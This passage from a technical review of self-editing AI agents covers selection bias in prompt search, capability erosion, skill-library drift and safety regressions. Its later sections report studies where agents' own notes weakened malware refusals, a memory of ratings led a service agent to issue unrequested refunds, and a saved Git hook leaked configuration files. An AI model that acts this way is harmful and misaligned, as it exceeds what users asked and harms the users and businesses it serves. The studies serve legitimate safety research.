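When the proposer saw only a score, it found nothing that carried over to new topics. This makes sense, because it couldn't tell from a low score whether a link was dead or a page failed to support a claim. Each useful rule from the earlier search addressed one of these faults.

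One of the two single-number searches accepted no edit, so the average of −0.021 comes almost entirely from the other, which must have lost about 0.04. On 120 tasks, a loss of that size could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single number is poor guidance than that it makes prompts worse.

Judging each report three times instead of once didn't shrink the gap between validation and held-out gains (0.049 versus 0.043). Two searches are too few to establish whether repeated judging helps, but any benefit is likely to be limited because it averages out the judges' inconsistency and not the luck of using those particular 24 tasks.

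### The gain that chance alone would produce

A held-out test set protects against selection bias only if researchers don't use it to choose the winner. If they run dozens of finished prompts on the test set and report the best one, that prompt's score is again biased upward.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how large a gain this can produce by chance. In one of their benchmarks, CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic. They divided the comments into eight groups by the identity mentioned, such as a religion or a gender. For each group they calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on toxic comments and on harmless ones. The lowest of the eight figures is the worst-group score. Researchers use this kind of score to catch classifiers that do well overall but poorly on one group.

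They compared a starting prompt with 36 others on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Automatic optimisers, including GEPA, had written 25 of the 36, and the other 11 were one-line edits that only changed how strict the model should be when unsure. The best of the 36 raised the worst-group score by 1.9 points.

To find out what chance would produce, they used a method called the Reality Check:

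1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the existing examples, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every prompt.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on this draw.
3. Subtract the gain that the prompt had on the real test set. What remains is noise around zero, as if no prompt were better than the starting one.
4. Record the largest of the 36 results.
5. Repeat this 4,000 times and average the recorded values.

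The average is the chance baseline. Every prompt gets the same examples in each draw, so the method allows for the correlation between the prompts' scores, which the simple formula for seven prompts leaves out.

For CivilComments the chance baseline was 2.7 points, more than the gain of 1.9 that the best prompt achieved. The p-value is the share of draws in which noise alone did at least as well as the real winner, and here it was 0.74. Marchenko and Somov ran the same analysis on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and on a toxicity test in six languages:

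| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best worst-group gain (points) | Chance baseline (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. The best gain in the six-language result was well above the chance baseline, but noise still matched it in 13% of draws, so the average alone is not enough to judge a gain.

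Most of the 36 CivilComments prompts shifted the model's balance between missed toxic comments and false alarms. But none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five significantly lowered it. So splitting the test into small groups isn't the only reason for the null result.

Small groups make real gains harder to detect, though. For the same prompts, the chance baseline for the worst-group score was about three times the baseline for the whole-test score. Marchenko and Somov showed this on MultiNLI by dividing the same answers into random groups. When they treated the test as a single group, 17 of the 22 optimiser-written prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt. With ten random groups, typically none was.

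### When another group becomes the worst

A worst-group score can also hide an improvement. In the six-language test, the starting prompt did worst on Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One of GEPA's prompts raised this by 6.1 points, a statistically significant gain that came mostly from catching more toxic comments. Accuracy for German fell slightly, within noise, and German became the lowest-scoring language at about 74.5%. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

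This error can only make the reported gain too small. Before the edit, the worst-group score is the Amharic score. After the edit, it is at most the Amharic score, so the reported gain can't exceed the gain on Amharic, the group that started out worst.

It can also reverse a ranking. Another of GEPA's prompts raised the worst-group score by 3.4 points and the Amharic score by 5.5. This prompt looks better than the first on the usual worst-group measure but slightly worse for Amharic, although differences this small could be noise. Reporting both figures avoids the problem.

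Tracking the group that started with the lowest score adds a little selection bias, because that group may have scored low partly by bad luck. Marchenko and Somov estimate that this bias accounts for less than a twentieth of the gains here. They had also named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data.

### Gains that did not carry over to other models

Across the three benchmarks, four optimiser-written prompts significantly improved Gemma's results on the group where it started out worst. Two were GEPA's prompts for Amharic. The other two, one from GEPA and one from an optimiser called APE, helped with a MultiNLI genre called *verbatim*. Marchenko and Somov ran all four unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the starting prompts.

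None of the gains held on either model. On GPT-4o-mini, all four turned into losses, and the two on MultiNLI were significant. On Qwen3-235B, the APE prompt again caused a significant loss, GEPA's MultiNLI gain disappeared, and both Amharic gains became small losses. The effects on the new models were 3.8 to 9.8 points lower than on Gemma, and all eight differences were significant.

Selection bias alone can't explain this. If a prompt had done well on Gemma only by chance, its gain would shrink towards zero in a fresh measurement, not become a significant loss. At least two of the prompts must have contained something that suited Gemma and hurt another model. Similarly, the fault in the GSM8K field order hardly affected one model but badly hurt another.

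Four gains on two classification benchmarks are too few to show how often this happens, and all three models are much less capable than current frontier models. But the check is cheap, since running the relevant prompts on a second model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

Intuition was an unreliable substitute. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before collecting data for their follow-up studies. Five held, four held in part and nine failed.

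### A validation score that cannot fall

Developers often judge an editing run by plotting its best validation score so far. In many systems, the loop keeps its highest-scoring version and never scores it again, so this curve can only stay flat or rise, even if none of the edits help.

Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, prove this for their own optimiser, which divides a prompt into sections and lets developers lock some of them. SPLICE keeps a handful of prompts at each step, has a language model propose several edits to each, and carries forward the versions with the best validation scores. They then report a case in which the rise meant almost nothing. The task, SST-5, is to rate the sentiment of film-review snippets on a five-point scale:

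| Accuracy (%) | Starting prompt | Final prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 54.0 | 59.9 | 5.9 |
| Test | 56.2 | 56.3 | 0.1 |

Acharya and colleagues say the search was fitting validation noise. It doesn't always do this. On AIME 2025, SPLICE raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 49.3% with the baseline prompt to 64.4%. But they report both scores for repeated runs only in these SST-5 experiments, so we can't tell from the paper how common the problem is.

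Counting only the surviving versions understates the bias. If a loop scores a hundred equally good prompts and keeps the best five, the luckiest of those five is also the luckiest of the hundred, so its score is as inflated as if all hundred had been kept. SkillOpt accepted very few edits, but every candidate that its gate scored was another chance for a lucky result.

Correcting the validation score afterwards is difficult because earlier scores determine which prompts the proposer edits next. With 500 validation examples, the 95% margin of error is 6.1 points for one prompt chosen in advance, and 10.3 points if it must cover about a thousand such prompts at once. But SPLICE's search selects its prompts as it goes, and the only valid margin Acharya and colleagues could prove for it is more than 24 points, which is too wide to be useful. The test score needs no such correction, because no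 test result influenced which prompt the search returned.

### Scoring a shortlist on fresh tasks

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose a procedure called SIREN for reporting results after a search. It needs a pool of tasks that the search never used:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts.
2. Split the fresh tasks randomly into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
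4. Score the candidates on the other half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with other random splits, ten in their main experiments, and average the results.

A lucky score in step 3 can raise a candidate's weight, but that score isn't included in the reported result, which comes from different tasks. In the simulation with identical prompts, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.4 points of the truth, even with fifty candidates. SIREN also gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

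They use gradual weights because, when two candidates are nearly tied, picking a single winner gives different winners from one split to the next, and the usual calculation misses this variation. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

SIREN's weights, however, rise only gradually with score. Each candidate's weight is proportional to eˢ, where s is its score between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The result is close to a plain average over the shortlist, but most developers need an estimate for the top prompt, because that is the one they will normally deploy.

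In the experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of this difference arises because the best prompt on a shortlist is usually better than the average one. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Selection bias was apparently small in these experiments, so the simulation shows more clearly how large it can get.

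SIREN is therefore better suited to comparing search methods than to checking one finished prompt. A developer with fresh tasks can measure the deployed version more directly by first choosing which version to deploy, then running it and the original on all of the tasks, as Lumer and colleagues did with their 500.

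## Damage that builds up over many edits

A test on fresh tasks measures one version of an agent, but many agents keep editing themselves after it. Each edit builds on the last, so small losses can add up even when every edit looks harmless.

*SKILL-KD* (2026) gives two examples from the edit histories of skills. In a skill for answering questions about documents, the editing model repeatedly changed the rule for extracting numbers to fit the latest evidence. Some cases led it to keep the unit, as in "10 mg". Later ones led it to drop any unit that the question had already given, such as "%", and it changed the rule again after a case about currency. The other skill, for spreadsheets, grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6. The cell repairs addressed real failures but were irrelevant to other spreadsheets.

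### Capability erosion

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, define this kind of loss for an agent that meets different types of task in turn. Let Rₜ be the editable part of the agent, such as its skill library, after it has adapted to type t. Let Lᵢ(R) be its average loss, such as its error rate, on tasks of type i. The loss on all the earlier types is a weighted average

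L_old(R) = Σ αᵢ Lᵢ(R), summed over every i < t

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Capability erosion occurs at stage t if

L_old(Rₜ) > L_old(Rₜ₋₁)

Erosion means that adapting to the new type made the agent worse, on average, at the old ones. So one old type can get worse without counting as erosion if another improves enough to offset it.

Erosion can continue for several rounds while the pooled average stays flat. Suppose that an agent starts with 80 passes on 100 old tasks and 40 on 100 new ones, and that every edit helps the new tasks exactly as much as it hurts the old:

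| Round | Old tasks passed | New tasks passed | Pooled pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 76 | 44 | 60 |
| 2 | 71 | 49 | 60 |
| 3 | 67 | 53 | 60 |
| 4 | 62 | 58 | 60 |
| 5 | 58 | 62 | 60 |

A gate that accepts any version scoring at least as high as the current one would accept all five edits. A strict gate like SkillOpt's would reject them, but would accept them if each edit gained just one more new task. A gate that tested only new tasks would record steady improvement.

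Scoring the old tasks separately reveals the loss but, as with repeated rewriting, only a comparison with the original version shows it clearly. A fall of 4 or 5 points on 100 tasks could be noise, but the total fall of 22 points is too large to be explained that way.

### What a constraint on change preserved

Yu and colleagues looked for erosion in agents that edited their workflows (the prompts and the order of steps), skills or memory notes. They compared ordinary editing with a constrained version that minimises

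Lₜ(R) + λ Ω(R, Rₜ₋₁)

The term Ω measures how much an edit disturbs what the old tasks rely on, and λ sets how heavily that counts. For text, practical rules replaced Ω. The workflow editor received a list of the original workflow's goals, output requirements and precautions. The skill library merged related skills before adding new ones, and the memory protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful.

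The memory experiment measures erosion most directly. Two models kept notes using Dynamic Cheatsheet, the method behind the sudden collapse on AppWorld. They learned from problems in three areas of maths, then from geometry problems. After the geometry problems, their average accuracy on the three earlier areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% with the constraint. The 2.3-point drop is about 28 answers out of 1,200. The difference between two independent runs of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

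For workflows, the researchers started from a version built for simple customer-service tasks on τ²-bench and edited it to handle complex ones. With GPT-5.1, the workflow edited without the constraint averaged 41.8% on the simple tasks (27 of 68), and the one edited with it averaged 52.8% (35 of 68). With GPT-5 nano, the averages were 46.8% and 55.7%. These figures compare two edited workflows, so they show that the constraint helped but not how much the unconstrained edits lowered performance from the original.

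The edits suggest that the damage may have come from validation steps, which the unconstrained editor kept adding. Such steps can stop a malformed result from ruining a long task. Once the workflow had enough of them, however, it rejected valid but slightly unusual actions and stopped tasks it could have finished.

The skill library held at most 30 skills and deleted the least used one when it was full. The agent learned from algebra, then geometry, then number theory. The constrained library ended 1.6 to 1.8 points higher on algebra, which fits the idea that it preserved older skills. But it was also 2.4 to 2.6 points higher on number theory, which the agent had only just learned. The constraint may therefore prevent forgetting only because it improves the library in general.

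A penalty on change should also slow new learning. Yu and colleagues find this trade-off in a simplified mathematical model but not in their measurements. Across six combinations of model and customer-service domain, the constrained workflow did better on complex tasks in four and equally well in two. The workflow runs allowed at most three rounds of editing, so slower learning might still appear over longer runs.

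They also derive a formula for how much a small update hurts the old tasks. If an update of size η follows the gradient g of the new tasks' loss, the old loss rises by about

(η²/2) gᵀHg

where H is the curvature of the old loss. The harm depends on whether the update changes something the old tasks are sensitive to, as well as on its size. This works for numbers that can change smoothly, such as weights. For text it is only an analogy, since deleting the word "not" from a skill is a tiny edit that can reverse a rule.

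### Library drift

An agent can also get worse without changing any old skill, just by adding new ones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, describe how this could happen in three steps. The agent keeps adding skills without checking whether they help. Near-duplicates and outdated skills then crowd out useful ones when it searches the library. Finally, it loads an irrelevant skill, which misleads it without causing any error message. They define library drift as the point where the agent does worse with its library than with no skills:

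E[pass rate with library Sₜ] < E[pass rate with no skills]

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports separate evidence that choosing the right skill gets harder as a library grows. In a controlled experiment, a model chose correctly 96 to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy delayed the decline.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues built a system called Ratchet to prevent drift. It works on short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP+, restricted to ones that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes failed. In each round, the system writes new skills from groups of at least three similar failures. For each problem, a search produces a shortlist, and the model then picks one skill or none. Ratchet keeps at most 50 skills active. It retires a skill after at least 100 uses if

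(successes − failures) / uses ≤ −0.10

They ran this for 100 rounds, then changed one part at a time. The gain is the average pass rate on 40 held-out problems in the last ten rounds minus that in the first ten, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the system | Gain (points) | Problems with a skill loaded (%) | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 73 | 50 |
| Never load a skill | 0.2 | 0 | 42 |
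| Always use the closest match | 7.7 | 98 | 42 |
| No guide to writing skills | 18.7 | 80 | 50 |
| Retire after 20 uses if score ≤ 0 | −1.9 | 19 | 2 |
| Allow 100 active skills | 31.7 | 75 | 100 |

The third row is the best evidence for part of the proposed mechanism. When the model couldn't decline a skill, the system loaded one for almost every problem and most of the gain disappeared. Irrelevant skills probably caused much of that loss.

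The evidence for the first part, unlimited growth, is much weaker, because no run removed both the cap and retirement. Doubling the cap barely changed the average gain, although the three runs varied more, from 17.2 to 44.0 points. Two filters for duplicates also proved unnecessary. Removing one raised the gain slightly, to 37.4 points, and removing the other raised it to 36.3.

### Retiring skills by outcome

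In the fifth row, the stricter retirement rule left two active skills, and the gain vanished. After only 20 uses, a useful skill can have a bad score by chance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues conclude that the stricter rule made the agent worse than having no skills, but the 1.9-point difference is less than one problem out of 40. A safer conclusion is that retiring skills too early wastes the benefit of writing them. Since every run had some form of retirement, the experiment doesn't show how much the normal rule contributed.

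The rule's score also never subtracts the pass rate the agent would have had without the skill, a flaw that more data wouldn't fix. Suppose a skill raises the pass rate on hard problems from 25% to 40%. Its score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the system retires it. Another skill that lowers the pass rate on easy problems from 90% to 60% scores +0.20 and stays.

This also affects their mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the score is an unbiased estimate of a skill's true contribution. Even if that assumption holds, the guarantee is only that the expected pass rate won't fall more than 35 points below the no-skill level. That level was about 26% here, so the guaranteed minimum was below zero.

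*EvoMoSkill* (2026) tests each specialised skill on a fixed set of tasks, so that changes in task difficulty don't affect the comparison between the skill's current success rate and its rate when it was added to the library. It retires a skill only after a sustained decline, and keeps the skill's text as an inactive draft.

Measuring a skill's gain over no skill would be better than using its raw success rate, but a gain of zero is still ambiguous. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that the model may no longer need the skill, or may fail both with and without it. A retirement rule should remove skills the model no longer needs, but removing one from a task the model still fails could take away text that a later revision might have made useful.

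In *Ratchet*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also tested their system with Claude Code on software repair tasks. The average pass rate rose from 65% without skills to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. The gain is encouraging, but selection bias inflates a peak score. In the Python experiment, runs that never loaded a skill still peaked 9 points above their starting score.

### Defective skills that shape later ones

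If an agent writes new skills with its old ones in view, a mistake can spread. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that later tasks often inherited the error in an incorrect skill. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, a paper from Tencent, model the process as follows. The pool of skills after round r is

Mᵣ = Mᵣ₋₁ ∪ G(Sᵣ), where Sᵣ ~ π(· | Mᵣ₋₁)

Here Sᵣ is the set of new skills, π is the process that writes them, and G is the gate. The new skills depend on the existing pool, so a bad skill can affect later ones. If G lets everything through, the pool only grows.

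They tested this on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The agent, running on a model called Hy3, wrote skills from its attempts for five rounds and had the whole pool in its prompt:

| Round | Skills without a gate | Pass rate (%) | Skills with a gate | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48 | 5 | 52 |
| 2 | 68 | 60 | 15 | 58 |
| 3 | 105 | 62 | 25 | 62 |
| 4 | 141 | 52 | 30 | 68 |
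| 5 | 179 | 50 | 37 | 72 |

Shang and colleagues define the threshold k* as the pool size with the highest pass rate, 105 skills in this case. They tested only five sizes, so the true peak could be anywhere between about 68 and 141. The observed peak could also be partly noise, because the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 30 points wide and the fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks. A rise and fall across five noisy scores isn't that unusual, though they argue that chance couldn't produce such different trends.

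The threshold also depends on the tasks. The pool of 179 skills that had apparently become harmful on long tasks still helped on 200 simpler problems, each needing a single shell command. The agent scored 65.5% on these problems with all 179 skills and 57.5% with only its three hand-written starting skills.

Skills can also conflict even when each seems harmless. The gate first checked every skill individually, then tested them together and added only those that improved the group. Without the group test, the agent ended with 58 skills and passed 64% of the tasks. With the full gate, it ended with 37 skills and passed 72%. The difference is only four tasks, so this is weak evidence at best.

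### Deleting bad skills or restoring a snapshot

To test whether the damage could be undone, Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from the final pool. This recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round three. Removing the same skills along with every skill that descended from them recovered 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. In one example, a faulty skill about git conflicts had led to two more, about merging and rebasing. Both stayed in the pool after the original was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks.

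The extra 5 points from removing descendants could come from removing inherited mistakes. But removing descendants also makes the pool smaller, which might help regardless of what the removed skills contained. Removing the same number of unrelated skills would help tell the two explanations apart. The extra gain is also only two or three tasks out of 50.

Shang and colleagues go further and conclude that no later operation can restore the earlier performance. This doesn't follow from their model. The weights never change, each attempt starts in its own container, and the pool only grows. The round-three pool is therefore still there inside the round-five pool, and deleting the 74 skills added since would bring it back exactly. The agent should then do as well as it did in round three, apart from chance. They tested the removal of selected skills, which is a different operation. (A retest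 would probably give slightly less than 62%, since round three had the best of five noisy scores.)

In another experiment, an agent stopped working after many edits but could have been restored from an earlier saved version. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, saved snapshots of an agent while a method called AHE edited its entire harness, including prompts, tool rules and the code that passes messages. In one run, which learned only from difficult exam questions, the snapshot after the third epoch scored 47.3% on held-out tasks of the same kind. It scored 25.0% on a different kind of task, compared with 21.2% for the starting version. The final version, two epochs later, scored 0% on both kinds of task.

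Restoring a snapshot discards every good skill added since, and it may not remove the skill that caused the trouble. The faulty git skill dates from round three, so the round-three pool contains it. If the agent resumed writing from that pool without a gate, it could create similar faulty skills based on that one. The snapshot also has to cover everything the agent can edit, since a bad rule may have spread from a skill into the prompt or the memory.

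Deciding when to go back to an earlier version is harder. Ratchet restores its best snapshot when the pass rate stays more than 10 points below the best so far for five rounds in a row. Waiting five rounds prevents one unlucky round from triggering a restore. But the rule would never trigger in the worked example above, because the pooled pass rate stays at 60%.

### Learning in sequence

Ordinary benchmarks reset the agent before every task, so they can't measure what it gains or loses by editing itself. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts 100 tasks in a fixed order in each of five fields, such as law and finance. The tasks get harder and often need skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees feedback and can write or revise skills. The same agent also attempts every task with its history and skills wiped each time.

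Working in sequence usually helped. In healthcare, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex's average reward rose from 0.379 to 0.614. But the skills may not have caused the improvement. Guan and colleagues also tested two models in three fields, letting the agent keep its past context and feedback without writing any skills. The average reward was 0.465 for independent attempts, 0.569 with the history alone and 0.568 with skills.

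In office work, too, GPT-5.3-Codex's overall reward was almost unchanged, at 0.718 independently and 0.723 in sequence, but its score on tasks that required an exact answer fell from 1.000 to 0.500. The reported averages imply there were only about four such tasks, so the drop probably came from two of them.

This design compares two ways of reaching each task. The agent doesn't return to task 1 after task 100, so the design can't show whether the final skills still work on the early tasks. That requires a replay, in which the agent attempts the early tasks again with its final skills.

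### Frozen libraries and transfer tests

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's skills both on the tasks it learned from and on new ones. Its 180 tasks form 30 families, each built around one procedure. The agent works through three learning tasks per family and updates its skills. The skill library is then frozen, so the agent can use its skills but can't repair them. The agent both replays the learning tasks and attempts three harder tasks per family. Of the harder tasks, one hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together.

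Averaging the results for ten models gives the following pass rates:

| What the agent had (%) | Learning tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.1 | 34.7 |
| Skills written from its own attempts | 44.1 | 32.1 |
| Records of its own attempts | 48.2 | 37.6 |

The learning-task figures for the last two rows come from the replay. Seven of the ten models did better on the replay with self-written skills than with no skills, but on the harder tasks only one did better and eight did worse. A developer who tested only the learning tasks would have concluded that the skills worked.

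The plain records did better than the skills on both sets of tasks. Lei and colleagues think turning a record into a skill discards useful details, much as repeated rewriting does. Some of the individual differences are small, and each model was tested on only 90 harder tasks, but the pattern across models is fairly consistent.

Larger libraries didn't reliably help. When Lei and colleagues required every update to add or revise a supporting file, such as a script or a template, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on the harder tasks rose from 37.8% without skills to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Flash ended with one of the largest libraries, and its pass rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

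### Snapshots between the start and the end

Replaying tasks only at the end can still miss damage that was repaired along the way. Zheng and colleagues replayed 80 training tasks after every epoch of their main run, which mixed exam questions with command-line tasks. The agent solved 34 at the start and 43 at the end. After the fourth epoch, it solved only six, because an edit had broken the code that constructs messages. The code was repaired in the last epoch. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a gain of nine tasks and missed that the agent had been almost unusable in between.

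The net gain of nine consisted of 13 tasks fixed and four broken. Zheng and colleagues also define a forgetting score

max(0, starting pass rate − final pass rate)

on the replayed tasks. In this run it is zero despite the four broken tasks, though some of those may have failed by chance.

They also tested each method on two held-out sets, a validation set with the same kinds of task as in training and a second set with different kinds. AHE and another method, TF-GRPO, each gained 17.1 points on the validation set. On the second set, AHE gained 6.3 points and TF-GRPO lost 2.5. That set has 80 tasks, so those changes amount to five tasks and two. The contrast is modest, but it did not show up in the validation scores.

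The amount of damage doesn't simply grow with the number of edits. Zheng and colleagues gave AHE the same training tasks in batches of different sizes, with one update per batch:

| Tasks per batch | Planned updates | Held-out pass rate, start to end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 38.2 → 23.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0 → 49.1 |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8 → 43.6 |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8 → 25.5 |

The runs with the most and the fewest updates both ended far below where they started. Zheng and colleagues suggest that small batches provide too little evidence for each edit, while large ones contain more traces than the editing model can analyze properly. Each row is a single run, and one broken piece of code can ruin a run at any batch size, so a batch size of 20 may not be best in general. But a run with only five updates still lost 16 points, so making fewer edits doesn't remove the need to test them.

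## Harm that the test suite does not measure

A developer could run the old and new versions of a skill many times on every task in a test suite, find no regression on any task, and still release a harmful edit. The comparison covers only the behaviour the suite tests. If a suite for a coding agent contains only bugs to fix, it can't show whether an edit has made the agent more willing to write malware.

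In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage in agents that had improved themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. Some of their agents retrained their weights, but others changed only their memory, tools or workflows.

### Better at fixing bugs, worse at refusing malware

SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies from past attempts and reads them before new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 software repair tasks, using Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen, with and without the notes:

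| | Without notes (%) | With notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair tasks solved | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Malicious requests carried out successfully | 0.6 | 20.6 |

The model refused 159 of the 160 requests without the notes and 87 with them. The drop is too large to be chance, but the notes may not be the only cause. The prompt with the notes also encouraged the model to use past strategies to complete the current task, which could make refusals less likely whatever the notes contain.

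Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, then faced harmful requests on BrowserART, a web safety benchmark. Across five models, the stored experience raised the rate of unsafe actions by 5 to 16 percentage points. As a control, they replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length, which raised the rate by at most 3 points. The content of the experience therefore mattered, and a longer prompt alone had little effect. Zhao and colleagues think the experience made agents less safe because records of completed tasks teach an agent how to act but rarely when to stop.

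Shao and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions. The refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the agent still solved 60% of the repair tasks. The instruction is easy to add, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

### High ratings for the wrong action

In another experiment, a shop's service agent had a memory of how customers had rated its past actions. According to the memory, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the exchange policy 2% of the time. When a user asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund that the user hadn't asked for.

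A test suite based on customer ratings would count this as a success, because it would test the right task but not measure the cost to the shop.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one run, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. None of the models did so without the memory. But the researchers had written the memories so that a bad action had the best record. The results therefore show how readily agents follow such a record, but give little evidence of how often one would arise in practice.

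In another experiment, a service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until it rose suddenly at round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have missed the problem. According to the logs, the agent had recently refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case experiment with 11 newer models. The replication isn't fully independent, since some of the same researchers worked on both studies. Averaging their results over the 11 models gives these rates of unsafe answers:

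| Area | Without memory (%) | With memory (%) | With memory and a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The warning was again an instruction in the prompt. It helped a lot in sales and much less elsewhere. Two models, however, seemed to do worse in sales with the warning. Their unsafe answers rose from 80% to 100%, but with ten cases per area, that is a difference of only two answers per model.

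Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition. The other ten models averaged 73% unsafe answers with memory, about the same as the 72% average in the original study, so newer models were not generally safer. Claude's result doesn't show that it is immune, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiment its rate of unsafe actions on BrowserART rose from 17% to 22% with stored experience.

### Tools that work but are unsafe

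An agent can also save code for later use, like the scripts in a skill. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of one pair, the agent had to unpack an ordinary archive and could save the tool it wrote. In the second, it had to unpack an archive that might contain a file path leading outside the intended folder. A tool that doesn't check for such paths could pass every ordinary test and still overwrite a system file.

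Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these cases the stored tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Shao and colleagues give no task scores for this experiment, so it doesn't show a trade-off between usefulness and safety. The unsafe rate also needs a baseline, because an agent writing new code for the second task might make the same mistakes.

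The replication found lower rates, from 24% to 56%. Liu, Yu and colleagues count a failure only when an agent reuses a stored tool, so the rate of zero they report before the agents could store tools is zero by definition and can't be used to measure how much harm the tools added.

Outside code was a bigger problem. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to package them as tools. The six models refused 0.3% to 7.3% of the time. Their instructions were to rely mainly on each project's readme file and use the code only for reference, which probably made the malicious parts easier to miss.

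A reminder to check for danger raised the refusal rate to about 69% for two of the models. In the replication, a similar reminder lowered the acceptance rate for malicious projects from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 83% for ByteDance's Doubao model.

### Choosing the most complete of three answers

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a method that rearranges the steps an agent takes. It started with a single request to Qwen2.5-72B to write a program, then spent 20 rounds improving the workflow on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Validation accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious programs, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful malicious programs rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

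The final workflow looks harmless. The model writes three solutions, and an ensemble step picks one. In one example, the step picked a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The program that contacted the server was more complete, and on an ordinary coding problem the more complete program would usually be the better choice.

Simple arithmetic shows how much damage such a step could do. Suppose that the ensemble step always prefers a program to a refusal, so that the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt refuses independently with probability 0.363, the workflow refuses with probability

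0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This is close to the observed 5.6%. But attempts at the same request are not independent, especially at the low temperature used here, so the model should refuse in all three more often than this. Other changes to the workflow may have contributed to the fall.

Telling the ensemble step to avoid harmful solutions raised refusals to 13.1% and lowered successful attacks to 77.5%. Shao and colleagues point out that someone has to find the harmful step before adding such an instruction, and it's hard to predict which steps an automatic search will create.

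### Skills learned from harmful requests

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied skills directly in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their main example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a developer uses the version-control program Git. The hook sends local configuration files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard setup. When someone later asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project, the agent installs the hook that leaks the files.

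The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-editing methods, including EvoSkill, SkillOpt and Hermes Agent's own review process. The agents alternated between harmful tasks and related harmless ones, updating their skills along the way. They then did three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only their skills.

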